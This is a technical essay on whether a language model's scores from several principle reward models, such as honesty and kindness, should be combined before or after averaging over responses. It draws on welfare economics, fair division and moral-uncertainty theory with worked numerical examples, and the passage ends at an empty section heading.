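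## The case for combining first: judging each response on its own

The even mix of A and B averages 0.5 on honesty and on kindness, but every novelist gets a response that scores 0 on one of them. Fan and colleagues use almost the same example to argue for the ex post order. An agent serves two users. One policy gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives them (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. Fan and colleagues combine the users' scores with the geometric mean. Averaging first gives the random policy a score of 0.5, which beats the steady policy, even though the geometric mean of every random episode is 0. Combining first gives the random policy 0 and the steady policy 0.5 − ε. Under the steady policy, each user's average score is ε lower, but the outcome is fair every time.

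The problem gets worse as principles are added. Suppose there are twelve reward models, and every response a policy gives scores 0 on one principle and 1 on the other eleven, with the 0 falling on each principle equally often. Every expected reward is 11/12, so the ex ante minimum is about 0.92, while the ex post minimum is 0. A developer who saw only the averages would think the model nearly perfect, but every user would get a response that failed completely on one principle.

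A harmful response harms the person who receives it, however good the model's responses are on average. If a language model tells someone that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe, its careful answers to eleven other people don't help that person. An average is a good summary when gains and losses fall in the same place, as when a power plant's clean days offset its dirty ones under a yearly cap, but a model's good and bad responses can go to different people.

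*Inequality and Uncertainty*, by the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006), discusses hazards with the same structure, such as terrorist attacks and tainted meat, which put many people at slight risk and badly injure a few. Suppose the citizens of a city are alike and equally likely to be hurt. A planner who compares their prospects finds no inequality, and spends on prevention only until the next measure costs more than the expected loss it prevents. A planner who compares outcomes spends more, because they also count the inequality of a few people bearing the whole loss.

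### The sure-thing principle

Adler and Sanchirico write for welfarists, who think that policies should be judged only by their effects on people's well-being. They argue that a welfarist who cares about equality should combine first. In their example, a policy called UNCERTAIN raises either Janet's well-being or John's by 900 units, with equal probability, and a policy called CERTAIN raises both by 400. Janet and John have equal prospects under both policies, so a planner who averages first chooses UNCERTAIN, which is worth 450 to each of them. A planner who combines first notices that UNCERTAIN always leaves one person 900 units ahead of the other, and may choose CERTAIN. (Both planners decide before the draw. "Ex post" does not mean deciding with hindsight.)

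The main argument for combining first rests on the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two policies would lead to equally good results in some state of the world, then how likely that state is and what exactly those results are should not affect which policy is better. Every ex post rule satisfies this principle because it values a policy as a sum with a separate term for each response, so a result that adds the same amount to both policies' sums cannot change their ranking.

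Under an ex ante rule, whether to change one response can depend on another response that its reader will never see. Suppose a policy gives response y or response z with equal probability. Response y scores (0.6, 0.4) on honesty and kindness, and the developer could soften it to (0.5, 0.5). If z scores (0.5, 0.5), softening y raises the ex ante minimum, the lower of the two average scores, from 0.45 to 0.5. If z scores (0.3, 0.7), softening y lowers it from 0.45 to 0.4. The ex post minimum takes each response's lower score before averaging, so softening y is an improvement in both cases.

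Adler and Sanchirico point out that someone who averages first has already accepted the sure-thing principle for each party, since an expected reward is an average of scores. General objections to expected utility, such as the evidence that people often violate it, therefore don't support the ex ante approach. Its defenders need to explain why the principle applies to individuals but not to groups.

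Diamond's reason was that a society also cares about whether its process is fair. Adler and Sanchirico reply that a fair process is different from equal expected utilities, and they adapt an example from Broome to show it. An official must give an indivisible good to one of two people, either by choosing the shorter one or by researching both family trees and choosing whoever has less Jewish ancestry. Nobody knows yet what the research would find, so only the second method equalises expected utilities, but nobody would call it fairer.

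They find the time inconsistency of ex ante rules even more troubling. Suppose the developer of the even mix can add an editor, a second model that revises each finished response, lowering its higher score by 0.3 and raising its lower score by 0.28. A becomes (0.7, 0.28) and B becomes (0.28, 0.7). Before the draw, the editor would lower the ex ante minimum from 0.5 to 0.49, so the developer should switch it off. Once the software has drawn A, A scores 0 under the same rule and its edited version scores 0.28, so the developer should switch the editor back on. Adler and Sanchirico describe planners who commit to such a choice in advance and later regret it.

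Adler and Sanchirico also give an example of how much well-being repeated redrawing can use up. A planner tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets 100 units of well-being, and can give up one unit to toss again. The planner values the two people's expected utilities at their sum minus half the gap between them. With T units left, stopping after a toss is worth T/2, because one person has everything. Tossing again gives both people equal prospects and is worth T − 1, which is more than T/2 whenever T is above 2. The planner therefore keeps tossing until 98 of the 100 units are gone.

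Epstein and Segal's formula also removes this inconsistency. After the coin picks A, the formula still counts A as half of an even mix, so the developer keeps the coin's result and leaves the editor off. Strangely, though, the developer's reason for not softening a blunt response to a novelist is then a kind response that nobody received.

### When every expected reward is lower

The main objection to combining first is that it can select a policy with a lower expected reward than an alternative under every reward model, as the ex post minimum does when it ranks C above the even mix. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every continuous rule that favours equality has this problem.

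The proof uses a policy that gives each ordering of some unequal scores with equal probability, such as (0.9, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half. Both expected rewards are 0.5. Under a rule that favours equality, this policy must be worth less than a response that always scores (0.5, 0.5). If the rule is continuous, the policy must also be worth less than a response that always scores very slightly lower on both principles. With the geometric mean, the difference in scores can be larger. The random policy is worth 0.3, so a response that always scores (0.45, 0.45) is worth more, although both its expected rewards are lower.

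Adler and Sanchirico accept this result but deny that it counts against the ex post order. Janet and John both prefer UNCERTAIN because each considers only their own prospects, not how well-being is distributed. The planner cares about distribution, so their agreement is no reason for the planner to switch to UNCERTAIN. CERTAIN also never leaves both of them worse off than UNCERTAIN would, because whichever way the draw goes, one does better under UNCERTAIN and the other under CERTAIN.

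Fleurbaey adds that people who agree before a draw do so without knowing what will happen to them. Suppose Ann and Bob could each have 2 units for certain, or a coin toss could give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Before the toss, both are indifferent. If they knew how the coin would land, the winner would prefer the toss and the loser would prefer the equal split. Economists normally give informed preferences more weight than uninformed ones. Fleurbaey argues that choosing the equal split gives priority to the informed preference of whoever would have lost.

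These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Across 1,000 novelists, the mix delivers 500 points of honesty and 500 of kindness, while C delivers only 400 of each. If honesty matters because of the total amount of truth people hear, C's 100 fewer points of honesty are a loss, even though the mix would have spread them unevenly. If each novelist needs a usable response, C serves all 1,000 tolerably, while the mix serves each of them well on one principle and not at all on the other.

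A developer can also limit how much average reward the rule gives up. Suppose the rule gives a weight of 0.7 to a response's lower score and 0.3 to its higher score. A and B are then worth 0.3 each, so a response that scores the same on both principles beats the mix only if that score is above 0.3. If the rule used only the lower score, a response that always scores (0.01, 0.01) would beat the mix, which is hard to defend on any view of what users need.

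### Fleurbaey's repair

Some ex post rules can also be too cautious even when inequality is impossible. Adler and Sanchirico give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who lives alone. A planner who applies a concave function to Crusoe's utility and then averages is more cautious than Crusoe, and may forbid a gamble that Crusoe would rightly take. The same thing happens in a larger group when everyone always ends up equally well off.

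The logarithm had this effect in the quotation example, where it favoured the cautious answer over a guess that had a higher expected reward under both reward models. The models agreed about every response, so a concern for equality cannot explain the choice.

Adler and Sanchirico say that some people might accept this extra caution as justified paternalism. Fleurbaey does not, and looks for a criterion that can favour equality without the extra caution. The criterion replaces the combined value of a response with its equally-distributed equivalent, the score x such that a response scoring x on every principle would be just as good. For a rule that adds up square roots, one averages the square roots and then squares the result. A response that scores 0.81 on one principle and 0.09 on the other has square roots of 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, so its equivalent is 0.36. This is 0.09 below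 its plain average of 0.45 because the two scores are unequal.

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three axioms, given here in terms of policies and reward models:

- Dominance: if one policy's response is better than another's however the draw turns out, the first policy is better.
- Weak Pareto for Equal Risk: if every response under both policies scores the same on all principles, the policy with the higher expected reward is better.
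- Weak Pareto for No Risk: if each policy always gives a single response, and one of these responses scores higher on every principle, the policy that gives it is better.

The theorem is that any ranking of policies that satisfies these axioms must favour the policy with the higher average equally-distributed equivalent. This average is the objective E[e(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y))], where e is the equally-distributed equivalent of the scores for response y.

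The proof has three steps. Pareto for No Risk implies that every response has an equivalent whose scores are all equal. Dominance lets us replace each response in a policy with its equivalent without changing the policy's value. Pareto for Equal Risk then applies, and it ranks the policies by their average scores. For example, suppose a policy gives (0.81, 0.09) or (0.64, 0.64) with equal probability. Under the square-root rule, it is as good as a policy that gives (0.36, 0.36) or (0.64, 0.64) with equal probability, which averages 0.5. It therefore beats a response that always scores (0.49, 0.49).

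Harsanyi assumed that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. Fleurbaey assumes only that society's ranking satisfies dominance, and derives the averaging over outcomes from the condition on equal risks. The axioms leave the developer free to choose how much to favour equality, so the equivalent can be the plain average, the minimum, or anything in between. The ex ante minimum satisfies both Pareto conditions and fails only dominance.

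To check whether a training rule has this form, we can ask what it returns when both scores equal x, and whether its value always rises when both scores rise.

| Rule for two scores | Value when both scores are x | Has Fleurbaey's form? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | x | Yes |
| Minimum | x | Yes |
| Geometric mean | x | Yes |
| Kolm function | x | Yes |
| Soft minimum | x | No: its value can fall when both scores rise |
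| Raw product | x² | No: it favours gambles |
| Sum of logarithms | 2 log x | No: it is too cautious |
| Rubric gate | x if x is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | No: it favours gambles below the threshold |

Medians and lower quantiles also pass both tests. Williams's soft minimum fails the second one. With a temperature of 0.1, it ranks a response that scores (0.51, 0.9) slightly below one that scores (0.5, 0.74), although the first is better on both criteria. The rubric gate fails in a different way. A policy whose responses always score (0.49, 0.49) gets 0, while a policy whose responses score (0.9, 0.9) or (0.05, 0.05) with equal probability gets 0.45, although its average on each criterion is lower, at 0.475.

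The product and the sums of transformed scores are easy to fix, and the fix changes only how they treat risk. The developer undoes the transformation after combining each response's scores and before averaging across responses, by taking the square root of a product of two scores or the exponential of an average of logarithms.

The repaired criterion also depends on whether failures coincide. Fleurbaey compares three hazards that each give two people a one-half chance of dying. Under the first, exactly one of them dies; under the second, their risks are independent; under the third, they live or die together. Ex ante rules, and sums of a concave function, treat the three cases alike. Under the equally-distributed equivalent, the first hazard is the most urgent to prevent and the third the least. Similarly, suppose two principles each score 0 on half of a policy's responses and 1 on the rest.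 The ex post minimum is 0 if exactly one principle fails each time, 0.25 if the failures are independent, and 0.5 if the principles fail together.

People who fear catastrophes might want the opposite order. Fleurbaey thinks this fear comes from the idea that a disaster for one generation would endanger later ones, which cannot happen when the numbers already include everyone affected. This defence is weaker for reward models, because separate scores do not measure how faults interact. A false statement about a medicine may be harmless in one context and deadly in another, so a response that is both dishonest and dangerous could be much worse than two responses with one fault each.

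### What the criterion gives up

Fleurbaey's criterion violates ex ante Pareto, as every ex post rule that favours equality must. It also makes the evaluation of a risk to one party depend on how the others fare. Suppose a developer can choose between an honesty score of 0.5 for certain and an even chance of 0.9 or 0.2, which averages 0.55. The kindness score is the same under both options, but their ranking under the ex post minimum depends on it. If the kindness score is 0.95, the gamble scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.5. If it is 0.5, the certain option scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.35. If it is 0.1, the two options tie.

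It seems reasonable to require that if some parties share the same risk, each of them expects to gain from it, and everyone else's score is fixed and unaffected, then taking the risk is better. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement and dominance together imply a weighted sum. The proof can be illustrated with three policies:

| Policy | First draw | Second draw | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
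| Steady | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Honesty gambles alone | (0.81, 0.4) | (0.01, 0.4) | (0.41, 0.4) |
| Both gamble together | (0.59, 0.59) | (0.19, 0.19) | (0.39, 0.39) |

The two draws are equally likely. By the requirement, gambling on honesty alone is better than the steady policy, because it raises honesty's expected score and leaves kindness's unchanged. The steady policy is better than gambling on both together, because it gives both a higher expected score. Gambling on honesty alone must therefore be better than gambling on both. But anyone who favours equality even moderately will prefer the joint gamble's (0.59, 0.59) to (0.81, 0.4) on one draw, and its (0.19, 0.19) to (0.01, 0.4) on the other. The joint gamble is then better on both draws, so by dominance it must be the better policy. To avoid the contradiction, we must stop favouring equality or give up one of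 the two conditions.

Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. It is harder to dismiss than Harsanyi's theorem, because the agreement it relies on does not depend on ignorance of who will win and who will lose. Fleurbaey worries most about the example of the dead, whose well-being is fixed but would still affect which risks the living should take. One reply is that it is reasonable to care whether a gamble could leave later generations worse off than their ancestors. For reward models, the corresponding reply is that a gamble on honesty matters more when honesty could become the weakest principle. This is plausible when the reward models' scales are comparable, and much less plausible when they are not.

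The geometric mean has a different version of the problem. A fixed kindness score multiplies every option by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking. But the geometric mean also takes a root of the honesty score, which brings back the extra caution that the repair was meant to remove. Suppose eleven of twelve scores are fixed and honesty has an even chance of being 0.9 or 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Averaging the geometric mean of all twelve scores over the two outcomes ranks this gamble below a guaranteed honesty score of 0.32. A developer who uses a geometric mean with a long list of principles is therefore very cautious about risks to any single principle, though not about risks that all of them share.

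Fleurbaey identifies the rules that avoid this caution in as many cases as possible. He requires that we compare policies by their expected rewards alone when all their responses rank the reward models in the same order, so that honesty, for example, always has the lowest score. Only the ex post generalised Gini rules meet this requirement along with dominance, continuity and equal treatment of the parties. These rules, which include the one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, weight each response's scores by rank and then average over responses. Adler and Sanchirico mention weighting by rank as one way to favour equality without extra caution, because such rules become a plain average whenever the scores within each response are equal.

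With such a rule, the two orders give the same value as long as the principles rank the same way in every response. They disagree only about policies like the even mix, where honesty scores lower in one response and kindness scores lower in the other. The rule's weakness for reward models is that it must treat the principles equally, while a developer may want honesty to count for more than conciseness whatever their ranks.

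### Mixing the two orders

Some economists think that choosing either order loses something. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, looked for a measure sensitive to inequality both before and after the draw. Their standard example compares three policies, shown here with the minimum in place of the Gini index, the measure of inequality they used.

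| Policy | Ex ante minimum | Ex post minimum | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (0, 0), half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), half the time each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many people would rank these policies in the order shown. The ex ante minimum gives the first two the same score, and the ex post minimum gives the last two the same score. A weighted average of the two minimums gives all three different scores.

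Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, give axioms that lead to a compromise of this kind. The most important is a dominance condition on both outcomes and prospects. If one policy gives at least as good a distribution of incomes in every state of the world and at least as good a prospect to every person, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better if it improves on either. A pure ex ante rule violates this axiom because it ignores some improvements in outcomes, and a pure ex post rule violates it because it ignores some improvements in prospects. Gajdos and Maurin prove that, with a few further conditions, the value of a policy must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ, but the axioms do not determine where.

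Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, applies the idea to a person instead of a planner. A man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to toss a coin for it with his brother. The toss would give them equal chances, but whoever lost would still envy the other. Saito's axioms lead to the formula

δ f(J_1, ..., J_n) + (1 − δ) E[f(r_1, ..., r_n)],

written here in the notation for policies, where δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much equal chances matter. Saito's f measures one person's payoff minus the discomfort that the person feels about being ahead of others or behind them.

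Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people chose between receiving one euro, giving it to the Red Cross, and an even chance of either. A quarter chose the even chance, which in Saito's model only someone with a high enough δ would do. This is evidence that some people value equal chances between themselves and a charity, but it does not show that a developer should value equal chances between honesty and kindness.

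Fleurbaey objects that mixed criteria have the faults of both orders. In the novelist example, using the minimum with δ = 0.5, the even mix is worth 0.25. If C scores (0.2, 0.2), the criterion violates dominance by ranking the mix above C, although both A and B are worse than C by the developer's own measure. If C scores (0.4, 0.4), it violates ex ante Pareto by ranking C above the mix, although C's expected reward is lower on both principles.

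The complaint is right that a mixed criterion has both faults, but the total number of cases with a fault does not increase. Suppose C scores c on both principles, with c between 0 and 0.5. For every such c, the ex ante minimum ranks the mix above C, which violates dominance, while the ex post minimum ranks C above the mix, which violates ex ante Pareto. A mixed criterion violates dominance when c is below δ/2 and ex ante Pareto when c is above it. The parameter δ thus divides the same cases between the two faults, and a developer who finds both tolerable in mild cases could reasonably prefer this to having one of them in every case.

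Fleurbaey later worked on a way to recognise equal chances within an ex post rule. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, a set of slides by Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), multiplies the equally-distributed equivalent by a factor that equals 1 when everyone's prospects are equal and is smaller otherwise. With square roots throughout, using Diamond's coin toss to choose between A and B is worth 0.25, which is better than always giving A, worth about 0.243. Response C is still better than both, at 0.4.

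Some conflict with dominance remains. An even chance of (0.99, 0) or (0, 0.99) is worth 0.2475, so it beats always giving A, even though both of its responses are slightly worse than A. Anyone who strictly prefers Diamond's coin must accept something like this. But because the factor cannot exceed 1, always giving a response with equal scores never ranks below a mixture of responses that are all worse than it. The ex ante minimum and Saito's formula do not guarantee this.

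*An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) extends the generalised Gini with a one-parameter term for how closely people's fortunes move together. The measure can favour shared fates. It can also favour a lottery among unfair allocations without treating it as equal to an allocation that is certain to be fair.

### Guarantees before and after the draw

A developer can also set separate requirements for the average and for the single response, instead of combining them into one number. Researchers in fair division, the study of how to share goods between people with different tastes, often work this way. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) begins with a lottery that gives all the goods to one randomly chosen person. The lottery is exactly fair before the draw, because nobody envies anyone else's chances, but afterwards one person has everything.

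A division that must be fair after the draw has a different weakness. If two people must divide a single indivisible good, one of them will always envy the other. Researchers therefore settle for envy-freeness up to one good, which means any envy would disappear if we removed one item from the envied person's share. A fixed rule can meet this standard every time and still favour the same person whenever a similar case comes up. Freeman and colleagues construct a lottery that is exactly envy-free before the draw and produces only divisions that are envy-free up to one good. Diamond's coin is the simplest example, since it gives Ann and Bob equal chances of a single good.

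Freeman and colleagues prove that no method can always achieve both guarantees and efficiency, meaning that no other lottery would give someone more expected value without giving anyone less. The same tension exists between C and the even mix. A somewhat weaker guarantee after the draw makes it possible to have fairness and efficiency before it. Their method chooses everyone's expected shares by maximising the Nash product, then builds a lottery over nearly fair divisions that delivers those shares. They also show that no other allocation rule achieves this.

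A language model could similarly maximise the ex ante minimum using only responses that score at least 0.2 on every principle. In the novelist example, this floor rules out A and B and leaves C. If the model could instead give responses scoring (0.9, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.9), an even mix would average 0.575 on both principles, and nobody would receive a response that scored below 0.25 on either. This policy would still violate dominance if another response scored (0.5, 0.5). Unlike a mixed criterion, the floor limits how bad the consequences can be for any one user.

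*Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) studies how to hand out goods that arrive one at a time, each immediately and without knowing what will come next. In that setting, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the usual fairness standards in every outcome, so Chen and Long use two intermediate standards. The first requires an outcome to be fair enough with high probability. The second, expected realised fairness, takes the score of the worst-off person in each outcome and averages it over outcomes, which is the same as the ex post minimum.

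Some progress is possible under the intermediate standards. Suppose a score of 1 means that everyone gets a proportional share after adding at most one extra good. If a separate roll of a fair die decides who gets each good, the expected score shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. Chen and Long's method coordinates the draws, so that someone who has just missed out on several similar goods is due to receive one. With many people, its expected score is at least about 0.38. Under the stricter standard of envy-freeness up to any good, no method can keep even the expected score above zero.

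In language model training, as in the online setting, a guarantee about every response is hard to keep because a sampled policy normally leaves some probability on bad responses. The ex post minimum is an average over responses, so it doesn't provide such a guarantee. Barak and Talgam-Cohen make the same distinction for facility location, where their ex post cost is an average over outcomes and not a limit on each one. Chen and Long give an inequality that limits how many responses can score badly for a given average. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the ex post minimum is 0.9, at least 80% of responses score above 0.5 on every principle. The other 20% could score as low as 0.5 on some principle, or a smaller share could score much lower.

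By comparison, when the ex ante minimum across twelve principles is 0.9, every response could still score 0 on one of them. A developer who needs to know how often responses are acceptable can train on that frequency by giving each response 1 if all its scores pass a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is also an ex post rule, but like the rubric gate it does not have Fleurbaey's form. It gives no credit for improving a response that will still fail, and it rewards gambles that sometimes pass more than steady responses that fall just short.

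## Whether a principle can be owed a fair chance

Diamond's coin is fair to Bob because Bob wants the good and has as strong a claim to it as Ann. Kindness is not a person and is not harmed when a language model gives a blunt answer. If a fair chance matters for a principle reward model, it must be because of what the reward model stands for. That could be a group of people, a moral theory that the developer thinks may be true, or one quality of a good response. To find out which, a developer can ask what would be wrong with a policy that always scored 0 on that reward model. The policy might be unfair to the group, be immoral if the theory is true, or give users worse responses.

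### Groups of people

Suppose two countries once fought a war, and people in each prefer a different account of it. Both accounts are accurate but stress different events. For each country, a developer trains a reward model on the choices of annotators from that country. Account A scores (1, 0) on the two models, account B scores (0, 1), and a bland summary scores (0.4, 0.4).

If people in both countries care what the model tells the world, everyone has a stake in every answer, and Diamond's argument applies almost unchanged. The two populations have equal claims, no answer satisfies both, and a policy that always gives A leaves the second country no chance of getting the answer it prefers. Under the ex ante order, this is a reason to mix. Adler and Sanchirico's reasoning also gives the ex post order some support here, because even with mixing, every answer pleases one country and slights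 the other.

The case for the ex ante order is stronger if people care only about the answers they receive themselves and the model cannot tell where a user lives. Each reward model predicts how satisfied a user from its country would be, but only one user reads each response. The ex post minimum compares that reader with a hypothetical reader from the other country, so it gives A a score of 0 even when the reader is from the first country and fully satisfied. The expected rewards avoid this because each is the average satisfaction of the users from one country. Someone who dislikes the mix because it disappoints half the users could apply a concave function to each user's own score, without combining the two reward models within a response.

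### Moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how to act when we do not know which moral theory is correct. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory measures how strong the reasons for it are if the theory is true, and the expectation weights each theory by credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain that this treats moral uncertainty exactly as expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. If each reward model scores choiceworthiness under one theory, and p_i is the developer's credence in that theory, the objective is

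p_1 J_1(π) + ... + p_n J_n(π).

This is a weighted sum, so the order is irrelevant and a fair chance adds nothing.

The order is irrelevant only if each theory values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) separates attitudes to empirical risk, which concerns what will happen, from attitudes to normative risk, which concerns which valuation is correct. The ordinary expected-value rule is neutral to normative risk but takes its attitude to empirical risk from the competing valuations. Suppose a cautious honesty theory values an even chance of a 1 or a 0 at only 0.3, and a kindness theory is equally cautious. A developer who values the mix of A and B under each theory, then weights by credence, gets 0.3. A developer who first weights the scores of each response gets 0.5 for A, for B and for the mix. *Expected value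 under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2019) describes this as the classic dilemma between ex ante and ex post approaches. Reward models avoid this dilemma because J_i(π) is an average by definition, so any caution has to be in the scores already.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare expected choiceworthiness with a version of Nash's bargaining solution in which theories take the place of negotiators. The best policy maximises

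(J_1(π) − d_1)^p_1 × ... × (J_n(π) − d_n)^p_n,

where d_i is the score of the disagreement point under theory i. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, no fact settles what would happen without an agreement. Their candidates include the worst available score for every theory, a random choice of theory according to credence, and doing nothing.

The bargaining rule takes the product of expected scores, so it uses the ex ante order. It builds in caution about which theory is true, but not about how a lottery turns out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare an option that scores (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability to one that always scores (2, 1). With equal credences, both have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With a disagreement point of zero, the bargaining rule values them at 1.5 and 1.41, so it ranks the first option higher because that option gives both theories the same expected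 score.

They doubt that this is the right kind of caution. In their example, James is unsure whether to give money to fight poverty or to improve animal welfare, and would like to split it. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, the bargaining rule supports a split. But it rates a weighted coin flip that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly, and few people who want to split the money would agree. Similarly, a response to the novelist that spends half its length on faults and half on praise might score (0.5, 0.5), the same as the average scores of the even mix of A and B. The ex ante product is 0.25 for both, but the ex post product is 0.25 for the half-and-half response and 0 for the mix.

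Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude either that the scores are not proportional to spending or that splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred a form of expected choiceworthiness, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

### Lotteries as bargaining power

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, and a lottery then picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small minority might win, so the majority has a reason to offer it a compromise. But they admit that the method looks less appealing if the lottery picks an option that almost everyone rejects. They therefore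 suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins.

Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.6 in the honesty theory and 0.4 in the kindness theory. A lottery between A and B would give expected scores of 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness. If C scored 0.4 on both, the honesty delegates would reject it, so A would win every time and the kindness score would always be 0. If C scored 0.7 on both, both sides would vote for it. The imaginary lottery therefore protects a minority theory only when a good compromise is available.

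In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give each theory an imaginary representative with a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning equals the developer's credence in that theory. The winner chooses the action, but the representatives can make deals before the draw. In one case, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a rescuer is evenly split between two views about how much a canary's life matters. Saving the giraffes scores (10, 10) on the two views, saving the canaries scores (20, 5), and leaving both shafts alone, which saves some of each, scores (16, 8). Without a deal, the lottery is worth (15, 7.5), so both representatives agree to leave the shafts alone and no draw is needed. The fair chance is the fallback that makes this compromise possible.

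### Proportional say in learning agents

Ecoffet and Lehman brought these ideas to reinforcement learning. Under their principle of proportional say, a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. In both voting methods they tested, the agent takes the action with the most votes rather than choosing by lottery.

In Nash voting, a separate sub-agent for each theory spends a fixed budget on votes for or against actions. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. Variance voting instead calculates each theory's vote for an action by taking the action's expected return, subtracting the average over all actions, dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplying by the theory's credence.

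The agents faced versions of the trolley problem in a simple grid world. In one version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group of X. These options scored −1, −2 and −X on a utilitarian theory, and −4, −1 and 0 on a deontological theory, which counts only harms that the agent causes. With X = 10 and equal credences, diverting scores about 0.49 under variance voting, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. In the experiments, agents with similar credences often chose to divert under variance voting. Under Nash voting they almost never did, because the sub-agent for the theory with more credence could always get the option it preferred.

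Variance voting uses expected returns as votes, but if the standard deviations stay fixed, it is equivalent to a weighted sum of rewards, and it no longer matters whether the rewards are combined before or after averaging. Extreme options can also distort the standard deviations. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rated far below the others, it weakened the utilitarian vote, and the agent more often let the trolley hit the larger group. A developer who divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation could have the same problem, since a few absurd responses in the sample can change how much each principle counts.

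### What a chance is worth to a theory

Ann and Bob both have real claims, but two conflicting moral theories cannot both be true, and giving a false theory a chance benefits nobody. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.9 that A is the right response and 0.1 that B is. Always giving A is right with probability 0.9. A lottery that picks each response with probability equal to its credence is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it raises the chance of a mistake from 0.1 to 0.18.

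Ex ante Pareto, however, is harder to reject for theories than for people. If the even mix has a higher expected score than C under every theory, the developer knows that the mix is better, whichever theory is true. The ex post minimum still selects C. With people, a planner could defend that choice on the grounds that the mix gives unequal results, but a low score from a false theory makes no one worse off. The moral theory reading therefore supports a weighted sum when the theories share a common scale, and an ex ante rule such as the Nash product when they do not. It gives little support to the ex post order if the scores describe the theories correctly.

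### Responses that a theory forbids

One objection to averaging first is that, on some theories, good responses can't make up for a wrong. Suppose an honesty theory forbids B because it hides the novel's faults. On that theory, a policy that gives B half the time is unacceptable even if it is truthful the other half.

The problem is easiest to see when no compromise is available. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man, George, in front of it. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives George a 10% chance of being pushed. One co-author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers a version that always takes the option with the highest chance of winning, under which George is not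 pushed.

| Approach | Chance that you push George |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0% or 100%, depending on the scores |
| Nash bargaining, with the worst scores as the disagreement point | 10% |
| Nash bargaining, with doing nothing as the disagreement point | 0% |
| Moral parliament, deciding by most votes | 0% |
| Lottery tickets | 10% |
| Nash voting or variance voting, in a single decision | 0% |

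A defender of averaging first can reply that a theory can rank gambles as well as responses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory's scores are utilities in the sense of expected utility theory, so a gamble's average score determines its place in the theory's ranking. If the honesty theory scores A, C and B at 1, 0.4 and 0, it ranks an even chance of A or B, which averages 0.5, above C. Anyone who rejects that ranking should change the scores, and can still average them first.

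Let x be the score that each theory gives to the response it forbids, so that A scores (1, x) and B scores (x, 1). An even mix of A and B averages (1 + x)/2 on each theory, which beats C only if x is above −0.2. If x is −9, the mix averages −4, and the minimum selects C whether it is taken before or after averaging. The expected score already accounts for how bad a one-half chance of the forbidden response is.

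The reply works only if the aggregation rule's result depends on how low the score is. In George's case, the result of the Nash product with the worst scores as the disagreement point does not, because rescaling a theory's scores never changes the solution. George's chance of being pushed is 10% whether the theory that forbids it scores his death at −1 or at minus one million. When a compromise is available, how low the score is matters again. With x = −9, the compromise C lies 94% of the way from the worst score to the best on both theories, and the bargaining rule selects it for any credence in the honesty theory between 0.06 and 0.94.

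Because expected choiceworthiness always takes the size of the scores into account, a theory with very little credence can determine the choice if its scores are extreme enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10^19 of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether this is a mistake.

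The reply also fails for an absolute prohibition, under which no chance of a forbidden response is acceptable. However low x is, a small enough chance of B, with A otherwise, beats C on the honesty theory. The chance must be below 0.6/(1 − x), which is 6% if x is −9 and 0.1% if x is −599. A developer can set x from the largest chance that seems tolerable. If that chance is zero, no finite score will do, and the theory is of little use for comparing sampled policies, which nearly always leave some probability on bad responses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise leave out theories that do not rank gambles by expected utility, and say they do not know how to include them.

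### What a score has to measure

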